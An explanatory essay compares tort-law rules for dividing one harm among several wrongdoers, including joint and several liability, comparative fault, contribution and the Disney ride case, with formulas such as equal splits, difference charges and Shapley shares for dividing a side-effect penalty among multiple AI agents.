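# Joint and several liability, comparative fault, and how to divide a side-effect penalty among AI agents

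## Who should be charged when several agents cause one side effect?

AI agents that share a workplace can together do harm that none of them would do alone. Suppose two warehouse robots each carry a large shelf into the same narrow corridor. One robot would leave room for a person to get past, but two fill the corridor, so the people who work there have to wait or walk round. Neither robot has done its job badly, since each is taking its shelf to the right place by the shortest route. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, used a corridor of this kind as one of their test cases.

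A designer who wants to keep the corridor open can penalize the robots for blocking it, and must then decide how much of the penalty each robot receives. Courts make a similar decision in tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, when several people have injured one victim.

The problem already exists outside warehouses. *Worse Together* (2026) points out that coding agents working for different people share computing clusters and merge queues, where changes to a shared program wait to be accepted. A dozen agents can clog a cluster even when the jobs from any one of them would barely load it.

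### What a side-effect penalty does

Designers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The reward usually covers the task and little else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues also expect unlisted changes to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

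A side-effect penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from an agent's reward for unwanted changes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the surroundings have moved from some baseline state, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. Walking round a vase costs a robot a few seconds, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. A robot whose task is to make an omelette has to break eggs, and there the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would have stopped the omelette too. Most later proposals have the same structure, according to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using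 Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A recent version, in *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), names the features of the environment that a skill is meant to change and charges the agent for changing any of the others.

What an agent is penalized for depends largely on the baseline, the state with which the designer compares the present. If the baseline is the state when the agent started work, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a conveyor-belt restaurant in which a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. The usual fix is to compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the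 agent is not penalized for it.

With one agent, comparing what happened with what would have happened had the agent done nothing also settles who is responsible for a harm, because any difference is the agent's doing. The comparison doesn't settle responsibility when two robots together block a corridor. The corridor would have stayed passable if either robot had stood still, so the comparison assigns the whole blockage to each. If the designer instead imagines both robots standing still, the comparison assigns the blockage to the pair but doesn't divide it between them.

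Broadening the list of harms does not help divide responsibility for them. *Be Considerate* (2021) extended a single agent's concern to the welfare of others in its environment and their continued ability to act. A blocked corridor would surely count as a harm under this approach, but it would still have two causes. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers developed most current safety methods with a single powerful system in mind, and that a "problem of many hands" makes accountability hard to track once many agents interact.

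### Three ways to charge two robots

Suppose the designer values a blocked corridor at 10 points of reward.

Under a split charge, the agents' charges add up to the harm. Each robot might lose 5 points, or one might lose 7 and the other 3 if the designer has a reason to hold one more responsible. Under a full charge, each agent is charged for the whole harm, so each robot loses 10 points and the charges total 20. A difference charge is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred if that agent alone had acted differently. If either robot had waited outside, there would have been no blockage, so each loses 10 minus 0, or 10 points.

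The full charge and the difference charge are equal in this version of the corridor, but they differ when one robot would do some harm by itself. Suppose one shelf in the corridor causes 2 points of delay and two shelves cause 10. The full charge is still 10 for each robot, and an even split is still 5. The difference charge falls to 8, because the other robot's shelf would have caused 2 points of delay on its own.

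The same choice arises in work on assigning blame among AI agents. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measured a group's loss as the gap between the best result it could have reached and its actual result. One property they considered desirable, which they called efficiency after the term in cooperative game theory, is that the agents' blame scores add up to exactly that loss. They also studied a score, similar to the difference charge, that equals how much the result would have improved if one agent alone had acted as well as possible. Those scores can add up to more than the loss, as 8 and 8 add up to more than 10. They can also add up to much less than the loss when the result would have improved only if several agents had all acted differently.

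Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted scores that explain a bad outcome fairly, which they distinguished from the problem of helping agents learn. The distinction matters here because there is an obvious reason for scores that explain a loss to add up to that loss, but there may be no such reason for scores meant to change behaviour.

### Why tort law is a natural place to look

Courts regularly hear cases like the corridor example. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, gave the example of hazardous waste. The harm is indivisible, meaning that nobody can separate it into parts caused by each party, yet each party's conduct made it worse. Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, described a gas power plant where the risk of an accident depends both on how often the operator checks the pressure and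 on how reliable the manufacturer's turbine is. Some legal rules let the victim collect the whole loss from any one tortfeasor (a person or firm legally answerable for a wrongful harm to another), and others limit each tortfeasor's liability to a share.

Economists have studied for decades how people behave under such rules. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), Kornhauser and Revesz modelled the efficiency of courts' rules for dividing damages. Their later survey, *Joint Tortfeasors* (2000), concluded that neither of the two main approaches is always better, and that which one deters better depends on how much of the damages the defendants can afford to pay.

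Jacob and Lovat identify a difficulty that also applies to AI. Liability is meant to compensate the victim and to give people a reason to prevent the harm. Compensation creates one debt, which the contributors have to share. In economic theory since Arthur Pigou's work in the early twentieth century, prevention requires each contributor to take into account all of the nuisance it causes. A single payment serves both purposes when there is one polluter, but two polluters who split one debt cannot each pay the whole of it.

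The economists wrote about firms and drivers, so applying their results to reward functions is an inference. It is fairly safe where their models assume only a party that picks the option that is best for itself, since a reward-maximising agent fits that description at least as well as a person does. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) made the general case for borrowing from law in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They argued that legal concepts can serve as a structural blueprint for AI systems because law and AI alignment both deal with delegation and the design of incentives. Their examples include the rules that govern employees' authority and a trustee's duty of loyalty. Rules for dividing liability among several wrongdoers could be borrowed too.

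### Some terms from law and economics

Under strict liability, an actor pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. For example, a demolition firm pays for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution with its explosives. Under negligence, an actor pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution that satisfies the law. A driver who hits a pedestrian pays if they were speeding, but not if they were driving slowly and watching the road. Economic models define due care as the level of precaution that minimises the total cost of harm and precautions.

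*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains how the two rules affect an actor who alone can prevent an accident. Suppose a haulier can spend money on care before each trip, and an accident does harm worth 1,000.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 4% | 40 | 70 |
| 60 | 3% | 30 | 90 |

The best level of care is 30, and both rules lead the haulier to choose it. Under strict liability, the haulier bears the full amount in the last column, so it spends 30 on care. Under negligence, with due care set at 30, a haulier who spends nothing still faces 100, while one who spends 30 is not liable and bears only that 30. Spending 60 would bring no further benefit.

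Under strict liability the court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the haulier did. The haulier also makes more trips under negligence, because a trip costs the haulier 30 but costs society 70, so some trips go ahead that are not worth their full cost. The penalty of Krakovna and colleagues resembles strict liability in that it depends on what happened to the surroundings and not on how careful the agent was, though this comparison is an inference.

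Marginal harm is the extra harm caused by a little more of one agent's activity. If one more robot trip an hour adds two minutes to the workers' waiting time, the marginal harm of that trip is two minutes, regardless of the total delay. Jacob and Lovat mean marginal harm when they write that a polluter must face the whole nuisance it causes.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. When one robot passes through the corridor while the other waits outside, the moving robot has nothing to gain by stopping, so this is an equilibrium if the waiting robot's penalty for entering would outweigh the time it would save.

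### How a penalty differs from damages

Damages go to a victim. If two firms each paid in full for one injury, the victim would collect twice, so the law has to track the total. A penalty is a number in a reward, and nobody receives it, so the robots' charges can total 10, 16 or 20 points without overpaying or underpaying anyone.

Economists have seen an advantage in making the injurer pay someone other than the victim. Full compensation gives the injurer every reason to be careful but gives the victim less reason, and no compensation does the opposite. Shavell showed that no liability rule based only on the two sides' care can lead both to choose the right precautions and the right amount of activity. Both would do so if the injurer paid the state for the harm and the victim bore the loss. A side-effect penalty is closer to that payment to the state than to damages paid to the victim.

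The total charged still affects behaviour. Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, gives the example of a polluting firm under strict liability. If a court charged the firm for every cancer case in the area, including those with other causes, worthwhile production might become unprofitable. But a payment above the harm can be justified. If injurers escape liability half the time, doubling the damages makes their expected payment equal to the harm.

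A second difference is that a designer can alter only the rewards of its own agents. Suppose a worker's abandoned trolley or another company's robot helps to block the corridor. A court could reduce the careless worker's own compensation or order the other company to pay, but the designer can do neither. If it assigns the worker a fair share of 4 of the 10 points, no agent's reward falls by those 4 points. Parties outside the designer's control are normal on shared computing clusters, where agents answer to different users whose goals may compete.

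Agents also respond to a penalty through learning and planning, whereas liability reaches people through lawsuits, which deter imperfectly. Shavell notes that victims do not sue when the case would cost more than they lost, that insurance can weaken people's reason to be careful, and that some injurers cannot pay. An agent's reward includes the penalty whenever the designer's measurements detect the harm, and no agent goes bankrupt. Much of the legal literature therefore does not apply directly, including Kornhauser and Revesz's finding that the better rule for deterrence depends on the defendants' solvency. The nearest counterpart to an insolvent defendant is the worker with the trolley, whose share the designer cannot collect.

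Learning also has weaknesses. *RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, ended with a success rate of zero in every training run. They had learned behaviour that avoided the penalty but achieved nothing. Keeping a task reward avoids that extreme, but Lindner and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem. When almost anything an agent does changes its surroundings, a heavy penalty can stop it from acting at all, while a penalty light enough to let it work may also allow real damage.

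## How does tort law charge several people for one harm?

A court that finds several people at fault for one injury first considers whether it can divide the harm by cause. If it can't, it applies its state's rule on how much the victim may collect from each wrongdoer. A wrongdoer who has paid more than their share may be able to claim the excess from the others.

### Can the court divide the harm?

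If one driver dents the door of a parked car and another later breaks its headlight, the owner has suffered two harms, and each driver pays for the one he or she caused. Damage from a chain collision is harder to divide. Suppose a careless driver knocks a car into the next lane, where a second careless driver hits it. The first driver is liable for all the damage, because the second collision would not have happened without the first, while the second driver is liable only for the damage the second collision added.

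Richard Wright, a law professor, and Ned Miltenberg, a practising lawyer, analysed collisions of this kind for the US Supreme Court in *Brief Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents* (2002). They wrote for a group of professors who supported injured workers against a railway company, so the brief is advocacy, though it quotes the legal authorities at length. The Court sided with the workers and refused to let the railway pay only a share, according to *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers*, LexPlug's summary for law students.

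The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes "restatements", summaries of American law that courts often follow but don't have to. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a volume on the apportionment of liability, published in 2000. Under its test, a court may divide a loss only if the evidence gives a reasonable basis for finding both that someone's conduct caused less than the whole loss and how much it caused separately. Whoever wants the division, usually a defendant, has to prove both points. Without enough evidence, the court treats the harm as indivisible.

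The Institute's previous restatement was less consistent. In one of its examples, two firms spill oil into a stream in proportions of 70 to 30, and a factory downstream can't use the water. Each firm owes its share of the factory's loss. In another, the oil catches fire and burns down a barn, and each firm is liable for the whole barn. A court could measure each firm's share of the oil equally well in both cases. Wright and Miltenberg point out that the newer test rules out dividing a loss merely because each party's contribution can be measured. Under that test, the loss of the barn could be divided only if each firm had burned a separate part of it, which isn't what happened.

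Pollution law is more flexible. A federal clean-up statute makes each polluter liable for the whole of a single, indivisible contamination, unless that polluter can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Guo (2010), in *Reasonable Bases for Apportioning Harm under CERCLA*, found that courts had rarely allowed such a division until the Supreme Court appeared to make it easier in *Burlington Northern*. Tucker (2010), in *All is Number*, explained that the Court held the contamination of one site could be divided by multiplying three factors, one of which was a length of time. Courts in pollution cases can therefore sometimes use measurements of each party's activity where courts elsewhere would use evidence of separate harms.

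Some harms are divisible in principle but not in practice. If cattle from two herds get into a field overnight, each cow eats particular plants, but nobody can tell afterward whose cow ate which. The modern approach is to hold each owner liable for the whole crop unless they can prove that their cattle ate only part of it.

### One loss of $100,000

Suppose a building contractor leaves a trench unfenced and an electrician on the same site leaves the lights off. A passer-by falls in and breaks a leg. The loss is $100,000, and neither mistake alone would have caused the fall. A jury finds the contractor 70% at fault, the electrician 30%, and the passer-by blameless.

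Under joint and several liability, the passer-by can collect the whole $100,000 from either the contractor or the electrician, or part from each. If the electrician pays it all, the passer-by cannot collect again from the contractor, but the electrician can claim contribution from the contractor. Kornhauser and Revesz explain that courts usually divide the loss equally or by comparative fault, so the contractor would owe the electrician $50,000 or $70,000, respectively. Under several liability, the passer-by can collect only $70,000 from the contractor and $30,000 from the electrician.

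| Rule | Passer-by collects | Contractor then pays electrician | Contractor's final cost | Electrician's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, contribution by fault | $100,000 from electrician | $70,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several, equal contribution | $100,000 from electrician | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, no contribution | $100,000 from electrician | nothing | nothing | $100,000 |
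| Several | $70,000 from contractor, $30,000 from electrician | nothing | $70,000 | $30,000 |

The final costs add up to $100,000 in every row. Joint and several liability lets the victim choose which wrongdoer to ask for the whole amount. People often describe it as making everyone pay for the whole harm, but the victim recovers only once, and contribution then divides the cost between the wrongdoers. When everyone can pay and contribution follows fault, the two wrongdoers end up paying the same amounts as they would under several liability.

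Joint and several liability among solvent parties is therefore a split charge, in the terms used for penalties. A full charge would take $100,000 each from the contractor and the electrician, and none of these rules does that. Where the law allows no contribution, one party may bear the whole harm, but the charges still add up to the harm.

These definitions imply that a designer who takes 10 points from each of two robots for one 10-point blockage is not copying joint and several liability. The legal rule would take 10 points from one robot and then make the other take over part of that loss. A designer who can subtract points from both robots directly can skip the transfer and give each robot its share at once.

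In court, it matters who has to pursue the contractor, because collecting money is difficult. Under joint and several liability, the electrician has to find the contractor, prove the claim and get the money. Under several liability, the passer-by has to do this for each wrongdoer. If the contractor has no money, the electrician loses $70,000 under joint and several liability with contribution by fault, and the passer-by loses it under several liability.

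### Contribution and settlements

Contribution comes mostly from statutes. A national body that drafts model laws for the states published its first act on contribution in 1939 and revised it in 1955, according to *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States*, a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018, last updated June 2026). States still differ a great deal. Alabama generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers. California allows a defendant to recover only what it paid above its own share, and allows no contribution to someone who caused the harm intentionally. Georgia bars contribution once a jury has divided the damages, because no defendant has then paid another's share.

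A settlement with one defendant can change what the other owes. Suppose the passer-by accepts $20,000 from the contractor and then sues the electrician. Some courts subtract the settlement from the loss, which leaves the electrician liable for $80,000. Others subtract the contractor's share of the fault, $70,000, which leaves $30,000. Under the first method, the passer-by recovers the full $100,000 loss and the electrician covers the shortfall from the low settlement. Under the second, the passer-by recovers only $50,000 and bears the shortfall.

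### From all or nothing to percentages

American courts once had to decide only whether each person was at fault, and had little reason to work out percentages of fault. Under a rule called contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. A wrongdoer who paid the whole loss usually had no claim against the other wrongdoers.

Scholars disagree about how old joint and several liability is. Vandall, in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment*, traces it to an English battery case of 1613 in which the attackers acted together. In his account, it was not extended to people who acted independently until 1916, when a Virginia court could not separate the damage that a railway company and a lumber company had done to one property. Wright and Miltenberg put the extension much earlier. They cite an example from 1771 and an 1876 Supreme Court decision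 that let the insurer of a lost cargo recover everything from one of two ships at fault for a collision.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "several", which used to mean "separate". A severally liable defendant owed the whole loss, but the victim had to sue each defendant separately. The word did not come to mean liability for a fraction of the loss until the reforms of the late twentieth century. The older cases support Wright and Miltenberg on this history, which mattered politically because some reformers argued that full liability for independent wrongdoers was a recent anomaly.

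Mississippi replaced the all-or-nothing rule with comparative fault by statute in 1910. Only seven states had such statutes by the mid-1960s, but more than forty had adopted comparative fault by the early 1980s. Only four states and the District of Columbia now keep the old rule, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018, updated June 2026). If the passer-by at the trench had been 20% at fault for looking at a phone, they would have recovered nothing under the old rule and $80,000 under comparative fault.

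Juries now had to assign a percentage to the victim's fault, and they could do the same for each defendant. This made it look odd to make a defendant with a small percentage pay for the whole loss. Most courts still kept joint and several liability, but legislatures cut it back in the mid-1980s, as the price of liability insurance rose sharply. More than three-fifths of the states passed some tort reform in 1986 alone, according to *1986 Tort Reform Legislation*, a law review study.

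Estimates of how many states had changed this rule vary. Cohen and Grabiak (1987), writing for the US Congress's research service, put the number at about half. Pressler and Schieffer (1988), in *Joint and Several Liability*, counted at least 33 that had abolished or substantially limited the rule within twelve years. Pressler was a senator who led the campaign for a federal limit, and Schieffer was his chief of staff.

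### The Disney case

The best-known case of a defendant owing far more than its share of the fault arose from a collision on the grand prix ride at Walt Disney World in Florida in November 1971. Aloysia Wood was driving one of the cars when her fiancé, Daniel Wood, rammed it from behind and injured her. She sued Disney, which sought contribution from Daniel. The jury found Daniel 85% at fault, Aloysia 14% and Disney 1%, and put her damages at $75,000. The trial court deducted her 14% and ordered Disney to pay the remaining 86%, or $64,500, although Disney's own 1% share was $750.

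Florida's Supreme Court upheld the order by four votes to three. In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood*, Grimes (1987) wrote for the majority that the judges could not be certain that the rule was unjust, and that the legislature was the better body to decide. Chief Justice McDonald, dissenting, argued that the rule had made sense under an older system in which only a blameless victim could sue and courts did not divide fault. Florida had replaced that system with comparative fault in 1973. In his view, a court that reduced the victim's award by her percentage of fault should also limit what each defendant paid to its own percentage.

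The $64,500 was the amount Aloysia could collect from Disney, before any contribution from Daniel. Florida began to allow contribution in equal shares in 1975 and changed to shares based on fault in 1976, but the later change did not cover an accident from 1971. If Daniel had paid an equal share, Disney's final cost would have been $32,250. Under the 1976 rule it would have been $750, the same as under several liability. Disney's final cost therefore depended on the contribution rule and Daniel's ability to pay, as well as on joint and several liability.

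The couple had married before the lawsuit, and Vandall attributes the result to spousal immunity, a rule that prevented one spouse from suing the other. The majority did not rely on that rule, but McDonald objected that Disney was paying because Aloysia had married the other wrongdoer.

By the time of the judgment, a 1986 Florida statute had made each defendant liable for its own percentage of the damages. The statute kept joint and several liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, when a defendant was at least as much at fault as the victim. Disney's 1% share of the fault was below Aloysia's 14%, so the company would have owed $750 if the accident had happened after the statute took effect.

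In 2006 Florida went further and removed joint and several liability from ordinary negligence cases. A defendant can ask the jury to assign a percentage of the fault to someone the victim has not sued, if the defendant names that person and proves their fault. Contribution has largely disappeared, because a defendant who pays only its own share has nothing to claim back. According to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), the rule survives for intentional wrongs and for economic losses from pollution. *Potential Exposure Under Florida's Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*, from the Florida law firm Rumberger, therefore overstates the change by describing it as complete abolition.

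### Five tracks and fifty states

By 2000 state laws on indivisible harm had come to differ so much that the American Law Institute set out five rules, which it called tracks, instead of choosing one, and left each state to follow its own law. The table applies the five tracks to the trench accident, assuming that $60,000 of the loss is economic and $40,000 is for pain, and that Track D has a threshold of 50% of the fault.

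| Track | Rule | Most the passer-by can collect from the contractor (70%) | Most the passer-by can collect from the electrician (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| B | Several liability | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| C | Joint and several liability, with reallocation of shares that nobody can collect | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| D | Joint and several liability only at or above a threshold of fault | $100,000 | $30,000 |
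| E | Joint and several liability for economic loss, several liability for the rest | $88,000 | $72,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and the passer-by still can't collect more than $100,000 in total. Under Track E, the electrician is liable for up to $72,000, which is all $60,000 of the economic loss plus 30% of the other $40,000. Track C differs from Track A only when a wrongdoer can't pay and the victim was partly at fault. The court then divides the unpaid share among everyone else responsible, including the victim.

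The Institute's commentary calls Track C the fairest way to handle a party who cannot pay. It objects that Track B puts all the risk of nonpayment on victims, including blameless ones. It also calls a threshold an imperfect way to protect people who played only a minor part in an accident, because when there are many wrongdoers, all of them may fall below it. Some critics say Track E is unfair to victims who don't earn wages, since more of their loss is non-economic.

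Two defenders of joint and several liability read this document in opposite ways. Vandall saw it as an attempt to use the courts to achieve a reform that some legislatures had rejected, since it presented four alternatives to the traditional rule as equals. Wright cited the document's comments on Track C in support of joint and several liability. Both readings have some basis, since the Institute expressed a preference but did not recommend that states adopt it.

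In their 2026 update, Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count 14 states with several liability, 29 with a modified form of joint and several liability, and seven that keep the pure rule. Those seven are Massachusetts and Rhode Island in New England, and Virginia, Maryland, Delaware, North Carolina and Alabama further south. The modified group includes California, which follows the pattern of Track E in negligence cases. Iowa combines Tracks D and E, so a defendant is liable beyond its share only if it was at least 50% at fault, and then only for economic loss.

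The totals depend on rough labels. The firm puts Colorado and Idaho in the modified group, although both generally limit each defendant's liability to its share, with exceptions mainly for people who acted together. It puts Arizona, which has much the same rule, in the several group. Moving Colorado and Idaho to the several group would change the totals to 27 and 16.

The trend away from the pure rule is clearer. The 2000 restatement listed 14 states, plus the District of Columbia, that kept the rule, though two of them already limited it. Half of the 14 states have since dropped the pure rule, including Arkansas, which changed to several liability in 2003.

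### Is it fair to ask one party for everything?

Wright defended joint and several liability in *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes* (1988) and again in the 2002 brief. He begins by arguing that if two careless people together cause a broken leg, each is fully responsible, because the carelessness of each was a cause of the whole injury. In the brief, he likens calling either of them 50% responsible to calling someone "50% pregnant". In his view, the percentages assigned to them only compare one fully responsible person with another.

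Wright and Miltenberg test the argument with an example of poisoned coffee. Four people, unaware of one another, each carelessly let one drop of poison fall into a cup, and it takes three drops to kill. If only three people had done this, each drop would have been necessary for the death, and each person would plainly have been responsible for it. Under several liability, the fourth person's carelessness would reduce what the other three owe, which seems strange. The brief calls the result a "tortfest", in which each wrongdoer owes less as more join in.

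The example supports letting the victim's family ask any one of the four for the whole loss, but joint and several liability is still open to the same complaint. If all four can pay and are equally at fault, contribution leaves each paying a quarter of the loss, and adding a fifth such person would reduce that to a fifth. Each person's final payment would stay the same as the number grew only if each were charged the whole loss, which Wright and Miltenberg don't propose. They accept that the victim can never collect more than the loss, and that the wrongdoers should divide it by comparative responsibility.

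Critics reply that each defendant should be liable only in proportion to its fault. The Supreme Court of Kansas, which ended joint and several liability in that state in 1978, saw "nothing inherently fair" in making a defendant who was 10% at fault pay the whole loss. Pressler and Schieffer collected examples in which the defendant with the most money had only a remote connection with the accident. In one, a driver high on drugs ran a stop sign and hit another car near a junction where the city of Los Angeles had failed to trim the hedges. The driver had no money, three other defendants settled for a total of $200,000, and the city had to pay the rest of a $2.16 million verdict. Cities and their insurers had an obvious interest in publicising such cases, and the examples don't show how common the cases were.

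McDonald went further in his Disney dissent and claimed that courts able to divide fault must also be able to divide causation. Wright has the better argument here. A jury can decide that one driver was far more reckless than another without learning which part of the victim's leg each driver broke. The Supreme Court of Illinois gave the same answer in 1983, in a passage that Grimes quoted. But the critics don't need McDonald's claim. They can accept that Disney was a cause of the whole injury and still think that someone who did very little wrong should pay very little.

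The two sides differ little when every wrongdoer can pay, because contribution based on fault then gives the critics the result they want. They disagree about who should bear a share that nobody can collect. McDonald observes that a victim with only one wrongdoer to sue already bears the risk that this person has no money, and sees no reason why a second wrongdoer should remove that risk. Wright and Miltenberg answer that a blameless victim should not end up worse off than the people at fault.

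The critics' principle is hardest to apply when one party's job was to protect the victim from another. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) describes a Nebraska case in which Teena Brandon reported a rape to the county sheriff's department. The sheriff did not try to arrest the two attackers or protect Brandon, and within a week they murdered Brandon. Brandon's mother sued the county for negligence. The trial court assigned 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers and 1% to Brandon, and ordered the county to pay $17,360.97, about a fifth of the total loss.

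The murderers were more to blame than the county, so dividing damages by fault will always give the county a small share. Yet the county had a duty to guard against exactly what the murderers did, and the worse their conduct, the less the county would owe for failing to stop them. The Supreme Court of Nebraska reversed the division because the state's comparative fault law did not allow a court to divide damages between negligent and intentional wrongdoers.

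## How is a shared harm turned into a figure for each agent?

Juries reach percentages such as Disney's 1% by judgement and don't have to show a calculation. A designer needs a formula, because a program must calculate each agent's penalty, perhaps thousands of times during training. Several formulas are available, and they can give very different penalties for the same harm.

### One harm with two causes

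Lando and Schweizer (2021) give a simple example in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*. The law allows two firms to emit 10 units of a pollutant each, and a firm that emits more is negligent. Firm A emits 15 units and firm B emits 25. The harm, in money, is the square of their total emissions, which is 40 × 40, or 1,600. Each extra unit therefore does more damage than the one before it, just as a second shelf in the corridor causes more delay than the first.

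The table gives the harm for each combination of choices.

| | B emits 25 | B emits 10 (due care) | B emits 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A emits 15 | 1,600 | 625 | 225 |
| A emits 10 (due care) | 1,225 | 400 | 100 |
| A emits 0 | 625 | 100 | 0 |

If both firms had kept to the limit, the harm would have been 400, so the excess over due care is 1,200. A's emissions alone would have done 225 of harm and B's alone 625, for a sum of 850. The other 750 of the 1,600 total arises only because both firms pollute, and the formulas differ mainly in how they treat it.

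### The formulas

Let H stand for the harm that occurred and n for the number of agents. An **equal split** charges each agent

H ÷ n

which is 800 for each firm. It requires no information about what either firm did.

A **split by activity** charges each agent

H × (the agent's activity ÷ everyone's activity)

A emitted 15 of the 40 units, so it pays 600 and B pays 1,000. Courts sometimes divide losses in similar ways. Lando and Schweizer mention divisions based on the amount of each pollutant, its toxicity, the length of exposure, or each firm's market share. These measures are easy to obtain, but they ignore how activity turns into harm. Suppose the pollutant did nothing below 20 units and killed every fish in a lake above that level. B's 25 units alone would have killed all the fish and A's 15 alone would have killed none, yet A would still pay 37.5% of the loss.

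A **difference charge** is

H − (the harm if this agent alone had acted otherwise)

and the designer has to decide what "otherwise" means. If A had emitted nothing, the harm would have been 625, so A's charge is 975. B's is 1,600 − 225, or 1,375. If A had instead emitted its permitted 10 units, the harm would have been 1,225, and A's charge falls to 375. B's falls to 1,600 − 625, or 975.

Lando and Schweizer use a cricket ground to illustrate the two comparisons. Due care requires a ten-foot wall, but the owner builds a nine-foot one, and a ball flies over it at more than ten feet and causes damage. If a court compares this with what would have happened with a ten-foot wall, the owner pays nothing, since the ball would have cleared that too. The owner pays for all the damage if the court instead compares it with not running a cricket ground. Nearly all scholars agree that courts use the first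 comparison, in which the owner takes due care.

But courts can't always measure what due care would have achieved. Lando and Schweizer suggest that a court without the figure of 1,225 might compare A's conduct with doing nothing, and that a court that also lacked the figure of 625 might treat A as the cause of the whole loss. A's liability would then rise from 375 to 975 to 1,600 as the evidence got worse, even though A's conduct was the same. A designer who can rerun a simulation with one agent's behaviour changed has less trouble with missing evidence, but any errors in the simulator would carry over into the charge.

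The **Shapley share** is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces together. If the agents arrive one at a time, an agent's share is the harm it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. If A arrives first, it adds 225. If it arrives after B, it raises the harm from 625 to 1,600, adding 975. A's share is the average, 600. B adds 625 if it arrives first and 1,375 if it arrives second, so its share is 1,000.

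The same method works from a due-care baseline, where each firm starts at 10 units and the total harm is 400. A firm now "arrives" when it goes over the limit. A adds 225 to the harm if it arrives first and 375 if it arrives second, so its share is the average, 300. B adds 825 if first and 975 if second, so its share is 900.

For any number of agents, the share of agent i is

the sum, over every group S of the other agents, of [s! (n − 1 − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

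Here v(S) is the harm that group S alone would add to the baseline, and s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three agents, for example, i arrives first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third.

The formula becomes harder to apply as the group grows, because the designer needs the harm for every possible combination of agents. Two agents have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. To calculate difference charges for twenty agents, the designer needs only 21 figures, which are the actual harm and the harm with each agent changed in turn.

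A **full charge** is H for every agent, or 1,600 each. A designer who thinks the firms should be liable only for exceeding the limit would charge 1,200 each. Kornhauser and Revesz called claims of these two sizes "full" and "partial" liability, as Lando and Schweizer note, but in their setting the victim could collect the amount only once.

### Which charges add up to the harm?

| Charge | A pays | B pays | Total | B's charge ÷ A's |
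|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 1.0 |
| Split by emissions | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.7 |
| Difference, against doing nothing | 975 | 1,375 | 2,350 | 1.4 |
| Difference, against due care | 375 | 975 | 1,350 | 2.6 |
| Shapley, against doing nothing | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.7 |
| Shapley, against due care | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 3.0 |
| Full charge, whole harm | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1.0 |
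| Full charge, excess only | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1.0 |

Under each of the two simple splits, and under the Shapley split measured against doing nothing, the firms' shares add up to the harm of 1,600. Under the Shapley split measured against due care, they add up to the excess of 1,200, so neither firm is charged for the 400 that two careful firms would have caused anyway.

The difference charges add up to more than the amount being divided, because each firm pays for the whole of the joint part. When the baseline is doing nothing, the joint part is 750, so the charges total 1,600 + 750 = 2,350. When the baseline is due care, the joint part of the excess is only 150, and the charges total 1,350. The Shapley shares add up to the amount being divided because each firm pays for half of the joint part.

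B's charge is never lower than A's in this table, but how much higher it is depends on the comparison. Under the difference charge, B's charge is 1.4 times A's when the comparison is with doing nothing, and 2.6 times A's when it is with due care. B emitted less than twice as much as A, but exceeded its limit by three times as much as A did.

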